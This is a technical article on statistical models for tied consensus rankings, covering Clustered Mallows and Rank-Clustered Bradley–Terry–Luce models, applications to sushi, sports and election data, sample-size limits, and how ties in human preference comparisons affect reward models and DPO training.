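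The Kendall version avoids this problem but still discards much of each respondent's answer. Suppose the consensus has fatty tuna first, cucumber roll last and the rest tied. Two respondents put squid first and cucumber roll last, but one puts fatty tuna second and the other puts it ninth. Both are at distance 8, although the first nearly agrees with the group about fatty tuna and the second strongly disagrees.

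This loss is harmless if the survey asked respondents only for the best and worst items, because the model then uses all of their answers. If they gave full rankings, the model can discard a lot of information.

### Why the tie pattern comes first

An analyst has to choose the pattern using probabilities rather than the smallest total distance, because a consensus that ties everything is at distance zero from every answer. The probabilities depend on the constant Ψ(α), the sum of e^(−αd) over all possible orders. This constant changes with the pattern, and no general formula for it is known.

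The problem is easier once the pattern is fixed, because Ψ is then the same whichever items fill the groups. The best consensus is therefore the one with the smallest total distance to the answers, whatever the value of α. Piancastelli and Friel search for it with simulated annealing. The program repeatedly exchanges items between groups, accepting many exchanges that increase the distance at first and almost none later.

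The best α is the one for which the average distance under the model equals the average distance in the data. The program simulates rankings with a trial α, multiplies α by the simulated average divided by the observed one, and repeats until α stops changing. (One sentence in the preprint gives this ratio upside down, but the listing of the algorithm has it the right way round.)

To measure uncertainty as well, they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, again with a fixed pattern. Updating the groups is simple because Ψ cancels. Updating α normally requires computing Ψ at both the old and the new value, but the exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues avoids this.

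1. Propose a new value α′.
2. Simulate a complete set of answers from the model with α′, one for each assessor.
3. Let S be the total distance of the real answers from the consensus, and S′ the total for the simulated ones. Accept α′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{(\alpha'-\alpha)(S'-S)}\times\text{(terms for the prior and the proposal)}\right\}.$$

The program tends to accept an α′ larger than α when the real answers lie closer to the consensus than the simulated ones do. The method is approximate because the simulated answers come from a chain of random swaps that stops after a fixed number of steps.

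For partial rankings, the program also fills in the missing places in each round, much as Vitelli and colleagues do for the ordinary Mallows model.

### Scoring and searching the patterns

To compare patterns, Piancastelli and Friel score each one by its log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives the answers. They subtract a penalty for complexity, the logarithm of the number of ways to fill the groups:

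$$\text{score}=\log P(\text{all answers})-\log\frac{n!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots}.$$

Higher scores are better. For ten items, the penalty is 0 if everything is tied, 4.5 for (1, 8, 1) and 15.1 for a strict consensus. The penalty does not grow with the number of assessors.

The score requires Ψ, which they estimate using a simpler model, the pseudo-likelihood. It builds a ranking one place at a time, choosing first a group and then a random item from that group. The best group with items left has weight 1, and any other group with m items left has weight e^(−αm). Suppose the consensus is a, b | c, d, α is 0.5 and the answer is a | c | b | d:

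| Place | Group chosen | Probability of that group | Probability of the item within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | top | 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 | 1/2 |
| Second | bottom | e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.269 | 1/2 |
| Third | top | 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.622 | 1 |

The product is 0.031. The exact probability is 0.028 with the Kendall distance and 0.035 with the Hamming distance, so the approximation is reasonable. The program estimates Ψ by drawing many rankings from the simpler model, dividing e^(−αd) by the pseudo-likelihood for each, and averaging the results.

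For ten items, estimation is unnecessary. A pattern with three single items, two pairs and a group of three can be filled in 151,200 ways. A program can list them all, count how many lie at each distance, and reuse the counts for every α. Listing them takes about as much work as one estimate from the 100,000 random draws used in the preprint, and the result has no random error. The 25 drivers in the Formula 1 example below can fill the groups in about 494 billion ways, so estimation makes sense there.

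The search for a pattern starts by merging items that assessors rank almost evenly against each other, beginning with the most even split. The suggested tolerance is √(0.5/q) for q assessors, or 4.2 percentage points for 280 assessors. The preprint justifies this as the standard deviation of a share near one half, but that standard deviation is √(0.25/q), or 3.0 points, so the rule merges items whose split is up to about 1.4 standard deviations from even.

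The program then tries every pattern that differs by moving one place between neighbouring groups. From (1, 8, 1) it would try (2, 7, 1), (1, 7, 2), (9, 1) and (1, 9). It moves to the best of these if the score improves, and otherwise stops. This greedy search can stop at a pattern that scores better than its neighbours but isn't the best overall, so it is worth running from several starting points. With ten items there are only 512 patterns, so it is feasible to try them all.

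Where estimating Ψ is too slow, Piancastelli and Friel suggest a second criterion, the share of pairwise preferences in the data that agree with the order of the groups, ignoring pairs within a group. This criterion has no penalty and can favour a pattern that ties every contested pair. On their sushi figures, a consensus that puts fatty tuna first and ties the other nine items scores 0.74, while their preferred six-group consensus scores 0.69. The criterion is best used only to narrow the search.

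### Simulations

The three simulation studies draw data from the model itself:

| Simulated data | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sets of 500 rankings, 7 items, pattern (1, 1, 3, 1, 1), Hamming | likelihood score | the true pattern came first in all 100 |
| 1,000 sets of 200 rankings, 10 items, pattern (1, 2, 4, 2, 1), Kendall | likelihood score, with the pattern known | the score picked out the right distance almost every time, and about 95% of fits put every item in its true group |
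| 100 sets, 15 items, pattern (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | share of agreeing pairs | the search often chose a pattern one move away from the true one |

In the second study, fitting the wrong distance recovered the groups about as often as fitting the right one. The simulations show that the search works when a group has tied items and its members depart from the consensus exactly as the model specifies. They don't test items that are close but unequal, which are probably more common in surveys.

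### Formula 1: a pattern taken from the points system

The first example with real data covers the 40 Formula 1 races of 2015 and 2016. Piancastelli and Friel dropped drivers who took part in ten races or fewer, which left 25. They based the group sizes, (1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 15), on the points system instead of searching for a pattern. Each podium place has its own group, and one large group holds the drivers who usually score nothing.

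| Group | Clustered model | Ordinary Mallows model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hamilton | Hamilton |
| 2 | Rosberg | Rosberg |
| 3 | Vettel | Vettel |
| 4 | Raikkonen, Ricciardo | Raikkonen, then Ricciardo |
| 5 | Bottas, Massa, Verstappen | Bottas, then Massa, then Verstappen |
| 6 | Grosjean, Perez | Perez, then Grosjean |

The two models differ only in whether they order the drivers within a group. The analysts imposed the ties, so the table is not evidence that Bottas, Massa and Verstappen were equally good.

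The clustered model scored −1,902 and the strict one −2,389. The comparison is doubtful for two reasons. Each score includes the places that the model filled in for missing drivers, so the two models were not scored on the same data. A fair comparison would sum over the possible orders. The strict score is also too low to be right. Giving every order of 25 drivers the same probability produces a log-likelihood of 40 × −ln(25!) = −2,320. The strict model does this when α is zero, so it should score at least −2,378 after its penalty of 58.

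### The sushi consensus

The second example returns to the 280 Tohoku respondents. The search gave a different pattern for each combination of distance and criterion:

| Criterion | Distance | Pattern chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | Kendall | (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3) |
| Likelihood score | Hamming | (1, 2, 2, 2, 3) |
| Share of agreeing pairs | Kendall | (1, 2, 2, 5) |
| Share of agreeing pairs | Hamming | (1, 2, 3, 4) |

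The pattern in the first row had the best likelihood score, by more than the random error in the estimates. With that structure, the fitted consensus was:

fatty tuna | tuna | shrimp | sea urchin, salmon roe | sea eel, tuna roll, squid | egg, cucumber roll

These groups have sizes (1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2), but the table gives (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3). All four patterns in the table run from the smallest group to the largest, so the preprint may list the sizes in sorted order, which does not change the penalty. Its other figures fit the displayed groups. It reports that respondents agreed with the order of the last two groups in 73% of comparisons. The pairwise figures in the next table also give about 73% if those groups have three and two items, but only about 67% if they have two and three. *Bayesian rank clustering* (2025), the paper on Pearce and Erosheva's rival model, also shows the Clustered Mallows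 result with three items in the second-to-last group and two in the last.

The fitted α had a 95% interval from 0.244 to 0.291. Across that range, the model gives fatty tuna a 24–27% chance of being a respondent's favourite, and egg and cucumber roll about 5%. The interval leaves out uncertainty about the tie pattern, because the analysts chose the pattern from the same data and then treated it as known.

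### Does the tied consensus really fit better?

Piancastelli and Friel report a score of −3,968 for the tied consensus and −4,342 for the strict one. The strict score can't come from a properly fitted model. Otherwise, the tied consensus's 374-point lead would be overwhelming evidence for ties.

If all orders are equally likely, the log-likelihood is 280 × −ln(10!) = −4,229. The strict Mallows model includes this case, so its best log-likelihood is at least −4,229, and its score after the penalty of 15 is at least −4,244. The published figure is almost 100 points below this minimum.

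The preprint contains enough information to recalculate the strict score, at least roughly. For each item in the strict consensus, it gives the average share of respondents who put that item ahead of the items below it. Multiplying the remaining share by the number of items below gives the average number of disagreements:

| Item | Items below it | Average share who agree | Disagreements per respondent |
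|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty tuna | 9 | 74% | 2.34 |
| Tuna | 8 | 67% | 2.64 |
| Shrimp | 7 | 68% | 2.24 |
| Sea urchin | 6 | 61% | 2.34 |
| Salmon roe | 5 | 65% | 1.75 |
| Sea eel | 4 | 65% | 1.40 |
| Tuna roll | 3 | 65% | 1.05 |
| Squid | 2 | 72% | 0.56 |
| Egg | 1 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Total | 45 | | 14.69 |

The average Kendall distance from the strict consensus is therefore about 14.7, compared with 22.5 for random orders. The best α makes the model's expected distance equal to this average:

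$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(\frac{1}{e^{\alpha}-1}-\frac{j}{e^{j\alpha}-1}\right)=14.69,$$

which gives α ≈ 0.269. At that value ln ψ(α) is about 10.135, so the log-likelihood is

$$-280\times(0.269\times14.69+10.135)\approx-3{,}946.$$

After the penalty, the strict model scores about −3,961, slightly better than the −3,968 for the tied consensus.

The percentages are rounded, so the strict score could be anywhere from −3,978 to −3,944 if they were all off by up to half a percentage point in the same direction. Independent rounding errors would typically move the score by about 4 points. In either case, the two models are roughly level, and the lead of 374 points disappears.

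The cause of the error is unclear. An α of about 0.63, more than twice the best value, would give the published figure, and so could a mistake in how the program coded the consensus. The preprint had not been revised by March 2025. A journal version appeared that year, and it is worth checking for a new strict score before quoting the comparison.

### A tied consensus that keeps the whole answer

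The tied model may also have scored lower than it could because it cuts up the answers. A simple alternative keeps them whole. Suppose that each assessor starts from a random strict order compatible with the tied consensus and then departs from it as in the ordinary Mallows model. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) uses this kind of two-step description for a wider class of consensus, in which some items need not be comparable at all. For ordered groups, with all compatible orders equally likely, the probability has a closed form:

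$$P(r)=\frac{e^{-\alpha K}}{\psi_n(\alpha)}\prod_{l}\frac{\psi_{n_l}(\alpha)}{n_l!}.$$

K is the number of pairs of items from different consensus groups that the respondent ranks in the opposite order to the consensus, and ψₘ is the ordinary Mallows denominator for m items. This model's normalizing constant can be computed without simulation. The model also distinguishes the respondent who put fatty tuna second (K = 1) from the one who put it ninth (K = 8).

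The same rounded percentages allow a comparison on the sushi data, using the same penalty:

| Consensus | Score |
|---|---|
| Strict, as published | −4,342 |
| Everything tied | −4,229 |
| Six groups, Clustered Mallows, as published | −3,968 |
| Same six groups, answers kept whole | −3,962 |
| Strict, recalculated | −3,961 |
| Same groups, but egg ahead of cucumber roll | −3,955 |

The last four scores are too close to rank with confidence, given the rounding. But they suggest that a consensus with some ties describes these data about as well as a strict one, perhaps slightly better, and that egg and cucumber roll shouldn't be tied, although the published consensus ties them. About 63% of respondents (176 to 104) ranked egg higher, which is more than four standard errors from an even split.

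In this model, a strict consensus with α = 0.269 predicts that 56.7% of respondents will agree with the order of any two neighbours. If the true split is closer to even, a tie can describe it better. A tie and a strict order fit equally well when 53.4% of respondents agree, and with 280 respondents the penalty raises the boundary to 54.3%. Squid and tuna roll, at 51%, are well below the boundary, while tuna and shrimp, at about 54%, are almost exactly on it.

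More data would not lower this boundary to 50%. If a million people split 53% to 47% and α stayed at 0.269, the model would still tie the pair, even though the majority's preference would be clear. This happens because the model has a single α, so it can't give one pair of neighbours a smaller margin than another. An analyst who reports a tied consensus from such a model should therefore give the actual split for each tied pair, so that readers can tell a 51% majority from a 63% one.

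## Testing whether items are equal: shared strengths, disagreement and sample size

Another way to get a tied consensus is to fit a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model that lets several items share one worth. The tie pattern doesn't have to be known in advance, but the fitting method must be able to produce exactly equal estimates.

### A penalty on differences

Masarotto and Varin (2012), in *The ranking lasso and its application to sport tournaments*, added a penalty for every difference between two items. With μ_i as the logarithm of item i's worth, they maximise

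$$\text{log-likelihood}-\lambda\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,|\mu_i-\mu_j|.$$

The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and the weights c_ij can vary by pair.

An example with two items shows why this produces exact ties. Suppose 53 of 100 people prefer a to b, and the weight is 1. The penalty in effect moves λ votes from the leader to the other item, stopping if the two become level. With λ = 3, the fitted split is exactly 50:50 and the items tie. A 70:30 split would become 67:33.

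The penalty also shrinks large differences, which is a drawback. Masarotto and Varin therefore weight each pair by one divided by the difference between its ordinary estimates, so that the penalty falls mainly on pairs whose estimates were already close.

They applied the method to the 32 American football teams of the 2010–11 NFL season, which played 256 games. Two standard criteria for choosing λ, AIC and BIC, gave nine and seven groups respectively. The largest AIC group has 16 teams, from Kansas City (10 wins, 6 losses) to San Francisco (6 wins, 10 losses). With only 16 games per team, the method ties these two, even though the ordinary estimates give Kansas City about a 70% chance of beating San Francisco on neutral ground.

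Grouping improved the predictions when Masarotto and Varin repeatedly fitted the models to half of the games and predicted the other half. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 139.9 for ordinary estimates to 117.2 for the BIC groups. But giving each team a 50% chance in all 128 held-out games would score 128 × ln 2 = 88.7, better than either. Half a season is too little data for 32 teams, and the penalty helped by making the predictions less overconfident.

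The method also works when games can end in a tie. Masarotto and Varin fitted it to 1,083 college hockey games, 125 of them tied, using thresholds like those of the Rao–Kupper model. One model can therefore allow for both tied games and teams of equal strength. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) discusses other ways to shrink the estimates when there are many players.

The groups the penalty produces depend on λ, and it is hard to say how certain they are. Masarotto and Varin called measuring this uncertainty an open problem and used simulated repeat seasons to get rough intervals.

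### The Rank-Clustered model

Pearce and Erosheva's Rank-Clustered Bradley–Terry–Luce model, published in *Psychometrika* in 2025, treats the grouping itself as unknown. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the groupings and worths before anyone answers:

1. Draw a grouping of the items. A grouping g with K groups has probability proportional to mᴷ/K!, where the analyst chooses m.
2. Draw one worth for each group from a gamma distribution.
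3. Give every item the worth of its group.

The assessors' answers then follow Plackett–Luce, so the model accepts full rankings, top-k rankings, subsets and pairs.

If the formula is taken as printed, setting m = 2 for ten items puts 46% of the prior probability on four groups and 94% on three to five. This is because the formula applies to each grouping separately, and ten items can form 34,105 groupings with four groups but only 511 with two. The number m is therefore not the expected number of groups, although it is easy to read it that way because it comes from a Poisson distribution. Before anyone answers, any given pair has a 24% chance of sharing a worth, and the chance that all ten worths differ is less than one in 100 million.

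Under the prior, the grouping with ten separate worths is only five times less probable than any one grouping that ties a single pair, and enough data can easily overcome a factor of five. Still, an analyst who finds a few ties among ten items should remember that the prior already made a few ties likely. Pearce and Erosheva suggest setting m to half the number of items when little is known, and checking whether other values change the result.

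To fit the model, a program alternates between two kinds of update:

- It proposes to split one group or merge two neighbouring ones. In a split, each item goes to either new group at random, and the old worth ν becomes uν and ν/u, with u drawn between 0.5 and 1.5. A merged group takes the geometric mean of the two old worths. The program accepts or rejects the change by a rule that allows for the different number of worths before and after (reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo).
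- It redraws the worths with the grouping held fixed. The race behind Plackett–Luce makes this easy, because once the program has filled in the waiting times between arrivals, each worth again follows a gamma distribution.

The share of rounds in which two items have the same worth estimates the probability that they tie.

### Simulations and four data sets

Pearce and Erosheva first simulated 50, 200 or 800 assessors and eight items in one, two, four or eight groups. Errors shrank with more assessors, and the model almost never tied items with different worths. But the test was easy, because each group had four times the worth of the next, so assessors preferred an item from the better of two neighbouring groups 80% of the time. By comparison, a 53:47 preference corresponds to a worth ratio of only 1.13.

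They then analysed four real data sets:

| Data | Answers | Main ties | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, Tohoku | 280 full rankings of 10 items | tuna with shrimp; egg with cucumber roll | 12 minutes |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2021 | 1,000 top-three ballots, 17 candidates | Knuth with Nezhad, behind Frey | 72.5 minutes |
| Eurobarometer, Great Britain | 1,005 rankings of 7 drug policies, nearly all complete | information campaigns with treatment; research with legal penalties | 12.5 minutes |
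| NBA basketball, 2023–24 | 1,230 games, 30 teams | four teams in first place, six in last | 22.6 hours |

The most probable sushi grouping is

fatty tuna | tuna, shrimp | salmon roe, sea eel | sea urchin, tuna roll, squid | egg, cucumber roll

This resembles the Clustered Mallows result, but it ties tuna with shrimp and swaps sea eel and sea urchin. The third and fourth groups may also belong together. Their estimated worths range from 0.094 for salmon roe to 0.078 for squid, which implies a preference of at most 55:45 between any two of their items.

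Both models tie egg with cucumber roll, although 63% of respondents ranked egg higher. Plackett–Luce estimates each item's worth from how it ranks against the whole list, so the estimates can fail to reflect a clear preference within one pair.

In Minneapolis, the winner, Jacob Frey, has a group to himself, which Pearce and Erosheva read as a sign of a relatively strong mandate. But the estimated worths, 0.274 for Frey and 0.218 for Kate Knuth, imply that only about 56% of voters prefer Frey to Knuth. The grouping also depends on the sample size. The analysis used a random 1,000 of the 145,337 ballots, and with only 100, Frey might well have shared the top group with another candidate even though his mandate would have been no weaker.

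Pearce and Erosheva describe information campaigns and treatment as strongly preferred to research and legal penalties in the Eurobarometer data. The estimated worths are about 0.089 for the first group and 0.072 for the second, or a 55:45 split. With 1,005 people, the evidence for a difference is strong, but the difference is small.

The groups are much less certain for basketball. An 80% interval for the number of groups runs from six to nine, and no team has more than a 3.7% chance of being in a group alone.

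### Should the tie pattern come first?

Pearce and Erosheva criticise the Clustered Mallows Model for several reasons. The analyst has to set the number and sizes of the groups beforehand, and may get them wrong. Choosing them from the data and then fitting the model to the same data hides the uncertainty about that choice. Fitting can be slow or approximate, and the model can't use pairwise comparisons.

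The first criticism is weaker than it looks because they overcount the possible specifications. They give 127 for seven items and 1,023 for ten, which are the numbers of non-empty subsets of the items (2ⁿ − 1). The correct numbers of tie patterns are 64 and 512, and an analyst can score all 512 with Piancastelli and Friel's criterion.

The criticism about uncertainty is fair to the published analysis but doesn't justify abandoning tied Mallows models. An analyst could choose the pattern using half of the assessors and fit the model to the other half, or average over patterns, weighting each by how well it explains the data. With the version that keeps answers whole, a program could score all 102 million tied rankings of ten items. The point about pairwise comparisons remains valid for the published model.

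Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, object that the Rank-Clustered model requires the analyst to tune the expected number of groups, and that its prior favours groups of equal size. For consensus rankings of ten items in three groups, that prior gives the uneven group sizes (1, 8, 1) a probability of only 0.16%. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley's prior makes all 36 three-group patterns equally likely, so it gives (1, 8, 1) a probability of 2.8%.

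Friel has since worked on a model that doesn't fix the pattern either. Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, estimate the number and sizes of groups from pairwise results, with a prior that favours few groups but allows many. They applied the model to 23 seasons of men's tennis, with 105 players in each, and found three or four tiers in most seasons. Running 10,000 rounds for 100 simulated players took 21 seconds, whereas the same number would take about 42 minutes at the speed Pearce and Erosheva report for the NBA data, though on a different computer.

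There is a good case for estimating the pattern together with everything else, particularly when there are many items. Neither approach explains why two items came out equal.

### Three causes of an even split

An even split between squid and tuna roll can arise in three ways:

| Cause | Answers | Share for squid, with ties split |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 100 declared ties | 50% |
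| Two camps disagree | 50 prefer squid, 50 prefer tuna roll | 50% |
| The sample is too small | 5 of 10 people prefer squid, but 60% of the population do | 50% |

The third case can easily happen. If 60% of a population prefer squid, a sample of ten splits 5 to 5 about 20% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry model that counts a tie as half a win for each item gives squid and tuna roll equal worths in all three cases. But if a canteen can serve only one of them, nobody minds which in the first case, while in the second case half the customers get the one they like less, and serving both would please everyone.

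Letting people declare ties distinguishes these two cases. Forcing each person to choose once can't do so, however large the sample, because a random member of two equal camps is as likely to pick either item as an indifferent person choosing at random.

Asking the same people twice can help. Let each person have her own probability of choosing squid, with an average of 1/2 and a variance of v across people. If her two answers are independent given that probability, then

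$$P(\text{same answer twice})=\tfrac12+2v.$$

People who choose at random repeat their answer half the time (v = 0), while members of two camps with firm views always repeat it (v = 1/4). A repeat rate of 75% would fit a population in which half have firm views and half are guessing, but also one in which everyone leans 85:15 one way or the other. The rate therefore shows that people differ, but not exactly how.

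The second question should come later in the survey, with the items' positions swapped. Otherwise people may remember their first answer, and someone who always picks the item on the left would appear to have a firm preference.

Rankings of more than two items can reveal opposing camps without repeated questions. Suppose 50 people answer squid | shrimp | tuna roll and 50 answer tuna roll | shrimp | squid. Each pair splits 50:50, which is consistent with a three-way tie, but shrimp comes second in every answer. If everyone were guessing, it would come second in only about a third of them.

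A single Plackett–Luce model misreads these answers in another way. If squid and tuna roll have worth 1 and shrimp has worth x, each observed answer has probability

$$\frac{1}{2+x}\times\frac{x}{1+x},$$

which is largest at x = √2, or about 1.41. The fitted model puts shrimp first, although it is nobody's favourite.

A mixture model describes this group better. It divides assessors into types and estimates a consensus for each, as Vitelli and colleagues do with Mallows models. Here it would find two opposite rankings and no ties. However, *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) notes that there is no clear criterion for choosing the number of types. If everyone saw the items in the same order on the screen, people who copied that order can also look like a separate type.

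Mixtures usually give each item a separate place or worth within each type, so they don't identify ties. Pearce and Erosheva left a model that groups both items and assessors to future work, and were unsure whether data could determine it. Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026) have since built one in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*. Two items share a block only if they have equal worth within every type of assessor. In the canteen example, squid and tuna roll would be in different blocks, because each camp prefers one of them.

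The model is unlikely to recover groups of assessors and items reliably from a survey with weak preferences and short rankings. Santi and colleagues simulated 120 assessors of three types and 160 items in four blocks. In the hardest setting, preferences between neighbouring blocks split about 62:38 and each assessor ranked only her top 16 items. With equal group sizes, two runs from different starting points agreed on the numbers of types and blocks in only one of eight data sets. In that data set, recovery of the true groups scored 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When preferences split about 75:25 and assessors ranked their top 64, the runs agreed in all eight data sets and the average score was 1.00.

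### How many people it takes to see a small preference

The third cause, a small sample, is easier to quantify. With 280 respondents, the standard error of a share near one half is about three percentage points, so a true 53:47 preference is one standard error from equality. The less popular item would be ahead in about 14% of such samples.

The next table shows how often a standard two-sided test at the 5% level detects different preferences, and how many people it needs to detect them 80% of the time:

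| True split | Detected with 280 people | People needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 6% | 19,600 |
| 53:47 | 17% | 2,200 |
| 55:45 | 39% | 785 |
| 60:40 | 92% | 200 |

These figures are for one pair chosen in advance. Ten items have 45 pairs, and if all ten were equal, about two pairs would look different at the 5% level. With 280 people, a simple correction for 45 tests requires an observed split of about 60:40.

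Models that estimate ties are subject to the same limits. In the Rank-Clustered model with only two items and m = 2, a tie and a difference are equally likely in advance. With the gamma distribution that Pearce and Erosheva used, the data multiply the odds of a tie by

$$\frac{(1/2)^n\,B(5,5)}{B(x+5,\;n-x+5)}$$

when x of n people prefer the first item (B is the beta function). If the observed split stays as close as possible to 53:47, the probability of a tie changes as follows:

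| People | Split | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 to 47 | 74% |
| 280 | 148 to 132 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 530 to 470 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 1,060 to 940 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 2,120 to 1,880 | 2% |

The preference is the same in every row. The model favours a tie in the smaller samples because the alternative assumes differences much larger than 53:47, with most of its probability on splits between 20:80 and 80:20. A 78% probability of a tie is good evidence against a large difference, but little evidence against a small one.

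Morel-Balbi and Kirkley found the same dependence on sample size in real data. When they treated 7,438 international football matches as results for 2,204 separate entries, their method tied all the entries. When they combined each team's results across the decade, the same matches gave 288 entries, which the method divided into six groups. The method also tied all 150 players in simulations with few matches, even though every player had a different strength. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley reasonably present such ties as a cautious summary of limited evidence.

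### Not shown to differ, or shown to be equal

To show that two items are equal, an analyst must first decide how large a difference would matter. If any split between 45:55 and 55:45 counts as equal for practical purposes, an equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within those limits.

With 280 people, the interval extends 4.9 points on each side of the observed share. Only a 140 to 140 split would pass, and that happens less than 5% of the time even when the true split is 50:50. An 80% chance of passing requires about 860 people, or about 2,400 if the limits are 47:53 and 53:47.

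| Answers | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 143 to 137 (squid and tuna roll) | 46% to 56% | undecided |
| 176 to 104 (egg and cucumber roll) | 58% to 68% | different |
| 505 to 495 | 48% to 53% | equal within the limits |
| 5,200 to 4,800 | 51% to 53% | different, but equal within the limits |

Squid and tuna roll are the closest pair reported for the Tohoku data, and both the Clustered Mallows and Rank-Clustered models tie them. An analyst can report that the 280 responses don't show which one the region prefers. But even for this pair, the analyst would need about three times as many respondents to conclude that the region likes them equally.

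## Ties in the human comparisons used to train and rank language models

Companies that build language models also collect paired comparisons, and they usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. A person reads a prompt, such as a question or a request for a summary, and chooses the better of two answers. The answers are the items, and each new prompt has new answers, so the companies cannot estimate each item's worth from repeated comparisons. Instead, they train a neural network to predict an answer's worth from its text.

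### How developers use comparisons, and what happens to ties

A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score r, the logarithm of its worth. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ of the difference between their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the canonical kind of reward model. Training minimises

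$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It trains the language model itself, using the same loss with the score difference replaced by a margin:

$$d=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_0(\text{preferred})}-\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right].$$

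Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the starting model's probability. The margin is positive if training has favoured the preferred answer. A smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model.

Public leaderboards use comparisons to rank whole models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a user sees answers from two anonymous models and picks a winner or declares a draw.

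| Use | Usual treatment of ties |
|---|---|
| Reward model | forbid them: people must choose one answer |
| DPO | drop them, or select pairs with a clear difference |
| Leaderboard | count half a win for each model |

The developers of Llama 3, for example, kept pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar answers. This was still the usual approach in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry the standard framework and gives only the two-outcome loss. It warns that the model's assumptions often fail and suggests Plackett–Luce and multidimensional rewards as extensions, but it does not suggest a model of ties.

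### Why a tied pair disturbs ordinary DPO

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of keeping tied pairs in the training data. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so they labelled one of the two similar answers as preferred.

If people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the ideal margin is zero, meaning that the trained model should favour neither answer more than the starting model did. But at that margin, DPO still pushes the model towards the labelled winner with half its maximum force. The effects of opposite labels on similar pairs cancel on average, but each label adds noise to training.

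On translations it had not seen, the model trained with β = 0.1 on only clear pairs had an average margin of 8.2 for clear pairs and 0.7 for tied ones, but the tied margins had a standard deviation of 13.2. The model strongly preferred one translation in most tied pairs, in no consistent direction. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training reduced that standard deviation to 4.8, but also cut the average margin for clear pairs to 2.4.

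### Two losses with room for a tie

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry probability in DPO with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula. A pair with a clear winner contributes −log P(win) to the loss, and a tied pair contributes −log P(tie). They set the tie-prevalence parameter so that equally good answers tie half the time. This gives θ = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and, in the notation used earlier, ν = 2 in the Davidson model.

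The gradient shows how hard each pair pushes its margin up (positive) or down (negative), apart from a common factor of β:

| Current margin | DPO, any pair | Rao–Kupper, clear | Rao–Kupper, tied | Davidson, clear | Davidson, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.67 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

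Both new versions pull the margin of a tied pair towards zero, and the Rao–Kupper version does so more strongly. It also keeps raising the margin of a pair with a clear preference until the margin is well above zero, because a pair with a small margin would probably have been judged a tie.

The Davidson version turns out to be close to ordinary DPO. With equally good answers tying half the time, its probabilities simplify to

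$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d/2)^2,\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2).$$

The loss is therefore the same, apart from a constant, as ordinary DPO with β halved, every clear pair entered twice, and every tied pair entered once in each direction. A developer can use this version without changing the software. Counting a tie as one win and one loss in this way is exactly equivalent to Davidson's model with one particular tie rate and a rescaled margin.

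### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues inferred the ties in these experiments from small differences in automatic scores, and no person declared them. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 versions of each sentence, which an automatic quality measure, BLEURT, scored. The best and worst versions formed the clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed the tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, people had already been required to choose between two summaries. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on those choices, then treated the pair with the smallest model margin for each post as tied.

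The table gives each method's best score over a range of β. The number in brackets is the KL divergence from the starting model, and lower is better for the same score. Where several settings shared the best score, the table gives the lowest divergence among them.

| Task and measure | Clear pairs only | Ties added, ordinary DPO | Ties added, Rao–Kupper | Ties added, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
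| Chinese to English, BLEURT | 67.1 (29.0) | 66.6 (18.2) | 67.1 (11.7) | 67.1 (13.3) |
| French to English, BLEURT | 76.5 (10.7) | 76.4 (8.5) | 76.6 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) |
| Summaries, % of wins over a human-written one | 71.5 (57.1) | 69.5 (70.7) | 68.0 (12.5) | 71.5 (54.1) |

(The first entry leaves out a run that scored 67.7 by producing translations three times too long.)

The Chinese results support the new losses, which match the best score of ordinary DPO with less than half the drift. The results are similar on COMET, a quality measure that was not used to choose the pairs.

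The two new versions also did better on summaries when drift was small. At a drift of about 10 to 13, they won 67–68% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs won 64%. Each figure comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about three points, but the same gap appears at most settings with little drift. An automatic judge picked the winners, though its verdicts were close to GPT-4's in a separate check.

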